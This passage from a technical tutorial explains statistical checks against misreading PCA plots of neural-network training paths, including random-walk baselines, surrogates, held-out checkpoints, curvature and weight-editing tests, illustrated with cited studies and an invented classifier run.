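Both surrogates can mislead. If a run is a perfectly straight line, its random-sign surrogates stay on the same line, so PC1 explains 100% of the variance in both the run and the surrogates, even though R falls from N to 1. Comparing R as well as PC1 is therefore safer. Shuffling removes momentum and mixes the large early steps with the small late ones, so a difference between the run and its shuffled surrogates may reflect the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. Shuffling blocks of consecutive steps keeps most of the momentum, and shuffling only among steps with similar learning rates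 keeps the schedule.

### A random-walk null for optimized embeddings

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Progressive Cramming* how much such comparisons can change how a result is interpreted. They studied optimized embeddings, not network weights. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model receives for one piece of input. They froze the model and adjusted a single embedding until the model reproduced the first token (word fragment) of a text, then the first two, and so on. The successive embeddings form a path. In spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 principal components explained 99% of a path's variance, which makes the path look very low-dimensional.

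They then built random walks whose steps had the same lengths as the real jumps, but in random order and random directions. This removes more structure than randomizing the signs does, because the jumps also lose any directions they shared.

| Model | Points on the path | Components for 99% of variance | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
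| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models, the real paths needed only 11–18% fewer components than random walks, so most of their apparent simplicity comes from adding up steps. At eight billion parameters, the path needed about 60% more components than a random walk. Without that comparison, a reader would see only 83 components out of 4,096 and conclude the opposite.

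Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the extra components in the largest model come from organized movement between separate regions, though they treat the number of components only as supporting evidence. They are right to be cautious, because a pull towards a centre or independent noise in each point also flattens the PCA spectrum and adds components.

Shuffling the real jumps tests whether a path stays in one region for a while and then leaps to another. If it does, short jumps should follow short jumps. The correlation between the lengths of neighbouring jumps was 0.00 in the smallest model and 0.44 in the largest, compared with about zero after shuffling. An earlier comparison with smooth curves couldn't separate the models, because every path differed greatly from those curves.

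The number of significant results was a poorer guide than the correlations. When the researchers measured a jump by the optimization steps it took, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.29 between the smallest and largest models, while the share of texts that passed the significance test rose from 38% to 100%. They attribute the second increase largely to the longer paths. Researchers should therefore report the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance.

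### Steps instead of positions

Onatski and Wang advise repeating PCA on the changes in the data. This advice also applies to training runs, where the changes are the steps δₜ. For a high-dimensional random walk of 1,000 steps, PC1 explains 61% of the variance in the positions but about 0.1% of the variance in the steps.

The comparison is useful because checks on the positions alone can seem to confirm a false result. Onatski and Wang found that after removing a few components from data without common factors, a standard test often rejected the hypothesis that the remainder was a random walk. This happens because PCA removes the slowest waves and the faster ones that remain keep crossing zero, but it can look as if a few factors caused nearly all the slow movement. In a training run, a remainder that seems to fluctuate around the PCA plane is therefore weak evidence that the run was confined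 to that plane.

PCA can mislead even when the data aren't pure random walks. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, found serious distortions even when only a small proportion of the variables were mildly persistent. They argue that differencing the data before PCA may be suitable even when the data tend to return to a mean. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 100 unrelated series of 100 observations each, some persistent and some not, and the first three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance.

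Centring the steps removes a constant drift, because that drift is the mean step. To preserve it, the researcher has to leave the steps uncentred, which is not necessary for positions.

In the invented run, the leading component of the uncentred steps holds 0.7% of their total squared length. This is about seven times what a random walk would give, so the drift is still detectable, but nearly all of each update goes in other directions. PC1 therefore describes where the run went over 1,000 steps but very little of any single step.

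PCA of the steps can't distinguish a drift from noise that is unusually strong along one line, because changing the signs or the order of the steps doesn't change any component's share. R can distinguish them, because back-and-forth noise mostly cancels while a drift accumulates.

### Held-out checkpoints and other runs

Another check is to find PC1 in one part of the run and measure how well it describes another part. GROMACS recommends comparing the first and second halves of a simulation. For two sets of perpendicular directions, v₁ … vₙ and w₁ … wₘ, it defines their overlap as

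(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)².

The overlap is 1 if the first set lies entirely within the second. For random directions in d dimensions, it averages m/d, or one in a million for a single pair in the invented classifier. The formula weights all directions equally, even those along which the run barely moved, so it helps to measure held-out variance as well.

The held-out points have to come from a separate stretch of the training path, as in Moore and Ahmed's influenza study. If training uses momentum, a gap between the two stretches also helps.

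In the first half of the invented run, PC1 captures 84% of the variance. The same direction captures 43% of the variance in the second half, and the first components of the two halves have an overlap of 0.51. Both the 43% and the 0.51 would be almost zero for a pure random walk, so we can conclude that a direction persisted, although about half of the 84% didn't carry over. Failing this test doesn't prove that a run had no structure, because a run that changed direction between the halves would also fail.

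Comparing separate runs requires shared axes. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Signals to Trajectories* about recordings of brain activity, where PCA can give each person components with a different sign, order and orientation. Researchers can fit one set of components to several runs and test it on a run they left out. If they compare weights, the runs should start from the same initial parameters, because otherwise their hidden units may end up in different orders. Comparing outputs on the same inputs avoids that problem.

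Tarasov and colleagues found that a shared subspace failed on new data. Using SmolLM2-1.7B, they trained one set of 256 directions jointly on 50 texts, then looked for each text's embedding within that subspace. The embeddings could reproduce 742 tokens on average. With the same directions and 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7. Separate directions for each text had given 957 tokens, so the drop was not due to the new texts themselves but to the shared subspace having been fitted to the original 50.

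If a second run of the invented classifier, with the same initial weights but different batches, had the same drift, the first run's PC1 would capture about 62% of the second run's variance. That would support the claim that the direction comes from the task and the starting point. If PC1 captured close to none of the second run's variance, that would mean the first run's drift was particular to its own batches or depended on chance events early in training.

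### Distances and loss away from the plane

Full-space distances show movement that a plot leaves out. One useful measurement is the average squared distance between checkpoints that are τ steps apart:

average ‖xₜ₊τ − xₜ‖² = σ²τ + μ²τ².

For a pure random walk only the first term is present, so doubling the interval doubles the squared distance. Drift makes the squared distance grow faster, and if the run is confined near a minimum, the squared distance eventually stops growing. In the invented run the two terms are equal at an interval of 167 steps, with random motion contributing more over shorter intervals and drift more over longer ones. Repeating the measurement on separate stretches of the run can reveal a change between early and late training that an average over the whole run might hide.

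Distances between finished solutions need a baseline as well. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same embedding and used different learning rates to reach several equally good solutions. The solutions were 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as they were, on average, from the start, but two equally long displacements at right angles would already give a ratio of 1.41. The cosines between the displacements are more informative. They were only 0.04 to 0.24, so the solutions lay in largely different directions from the start. The low-dimensional path was therefore a property of one optimization run and not of the set of solutions.

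We can also measure what the plane leaves out by rebuilding each checkpoint from its two plotted coordinates. The distance between the real checkpoint and the rebuilt one is the reconstruction error. In the invented run, the plane leaves out only 6% of the variance, but the plotted distance between neighbouring checkpoints is about 9% of their true distance.

Projection error matters most if it changes the loss, so we should compare the model's loss at a checkpoint with its loss at the checkpoint's reconstruction from the projection. If the final checkpoint has a loss of 0.30 and its reconstruction has a loss of 0.95, the plot's contours are a poor guide to the loss along this run, however much variance the projection explains. Matching losses would be reassuring only for the data used to measure them.

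A variance threshold can't replace this measurement. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 components explained 99% of the variance, but rebuilding the embeddings accurately enough to reproduce the text required substantially more components. The errors clustered at the beginning of the text, where one wrong token can cause errors in everything that follows.

### Extreme curvatures

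To check a plot-based claim that a run ended at a minimum, one can measure the size of the gradient and the lowest and highest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the final checkpoint. Hessian-vector products make it feasible to compute these eigenvalues for large networks. The useful baseline is the average curvature along random directions, since a random walk has no loss to compare.

Suppose the invented classifier has almost zero gradient, an average curvature of 0.02, and extreme curvatures of −3 and 400. Random slices would show a bowl, but the checkpoint is a saddle of the training loss. We can then move the weights a small distance both ways along the direction with curvature −3 and measure the training and test losses. If the training loss falls and the test loss rises, the run had not reached a minimum, but we can't conclude that a better classifier lies nearby.

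The eigenvalues describe only the immediate neighbourhood of one checkpoint, and they depend on the data. Small batches can give noisy estimates, so researchers should confirm the result on a second, larger batch. Checking the training loss also can't identify directions that damage some other behaviour, so researchers need to search for those using the behaviour itself.

### Keeping or deleting the projected part

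None of these geometric tests shows whether the plotted directions matter for what the network does. To find out, researchers can edit the weights and test the model again. If B is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, then BBᵀ(θ − θ₀) is the part of the total change that lies along them. The two edited models are

keep: θ₀ + BBᵀ(θ − θ₀)

delete: θ − BBᵀ(θ − θ₀).

Keeping only the chosen part of the weight change tests whether that part is enough, and deleting it tests whether the model needs it. Both tests require controls, because any large change to the weights can break a network. A good control for deletion is a random displacement of the same length.

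*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) applied both edits to small transformers that learned three arithmetic tasks at once. The models grokked at all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Xu ran PCA on the checkpoints after subtracting the initial weights, and PC1 explained 90–97% of the variance. Keeping five components, with the output layers and input embeddings left at their trained values, gave models with about 94–99% accuracy averaged over the tasks. Deleting any one of the first three components destroyed performance on all three tasks.

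The "keep" result is weaker evidence of low-dimensional learning than it seems, because the PCA used the final checkpoint to find the components. In any run, the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones is a single direction that rebuilds the final model perfectly. Even in a pure random walk, the first five uncentred components contain about 96% of the squared final displacement. A harder test would rebuild checkpoints left out of the PCA, as forecasts of later checkpoints in reinforcement learning do.

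The "delete" result is more informative, particularly for the second and third components. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance, but the networks could not work without them. A control with random displacements of the same lengths would show whether the networks depended on those directions in particular or were fragile to displacements of that size in general.

Xu also found that keeping the 50 largest terms in the singular value decomposition of each matrix's change preserved about 88% of its squared size, but the models still performed at chance. Explained variance would therefore have been a badly misleading measure of how well the models still worked.

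Testing whether training needs particular directions requires a new run with updates restricted to them, compared with a run restricted to other directions that contain as much of the gradient. Editing a finished model can't establish this. The experiments on sharp directions and grokking showed that a subspace can hold most of the gradient or most of the path's variance and still be too small for the model to learn in.

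Researchers can also add movement instead of removing it. In the earlier grokking study, Xu found that sensitivity to the order of two gradient steps rose before the network generalized. To test whether this caused grokking, Xu periodically pushed the weights along the direction of that sensitivity, by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. All 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200, which suggests that a signal can precede generalization without being able to cause it.

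Suppose the invented classifier has 90% accuracy. It scores 58% when we keep only the change along PC1, 11% when we delete that change, and 88% after a random displacement of the same length. We can conclude that its accuracy depends on the change along PC1 and also on changes in other directions. This conclusion covers only the behaviour we measured. To make a claim about a chat model's safety, we would have to repeat the edits and count responses to harmful requests. To make a claim about a stage of learning, we would need a separate measure that changes at the same time, as error on new tasks did in the regression transformers.

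The table lists the tests in order of increasing effort. Some entries for the random walk are blank because a random walk alone can't be used to predict a network's loss or behaviour.

| Test | Input | Pure random walk | Invented run | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine content | Coordinates on PC1 and PC2 | About 100% on both | 99% and 100% | Drift and a real midpoint turn also score high |
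| Net displacement, R | Steps and end points | 1 | 7 | Momentum raises it; a return trip lowers it |
| Random signs | Inner products of steps | PC1 stays at 61% | PC1 falls from 90% to 61% | A straight path keeps its PC1 share |
| Shuffled steps | Inner products of steps | PC1 stays at 61% | PC1 stays at 90% | Schedule and momentum affect the order |
| PCA of steps | Inner products of steps | 0.1% per component | 0.7% on the first | Strong noise along one line looks the same |
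| Held-out half | Two stretches of one run | PC1 captures almost nothing | PC1 captures 43% | A real change of direction also fails |
| Second run | Runs with the same initial weights | PC1 captures almost nothing | PC1 captures 62% | Reordered units hide a match |
| Squared distances | Pairs of checkpoints | Grow in proportion to time | Grow faster, mainly beyond 167 steps | Averages hide changes during training |
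| Rebuilt checkpoints | Model and data | – | Loss 0.95 instead of 0.30 | Equal loss can hide different behaviour |
| Extreme curvatures | Model and data | – | −3 and 400 | Valid only near one checkpoint |
| Keep or delete PC1 | Model and behavioural tests | – | 58% and 11% accuracy, from 90% | Any large edit can break a network |
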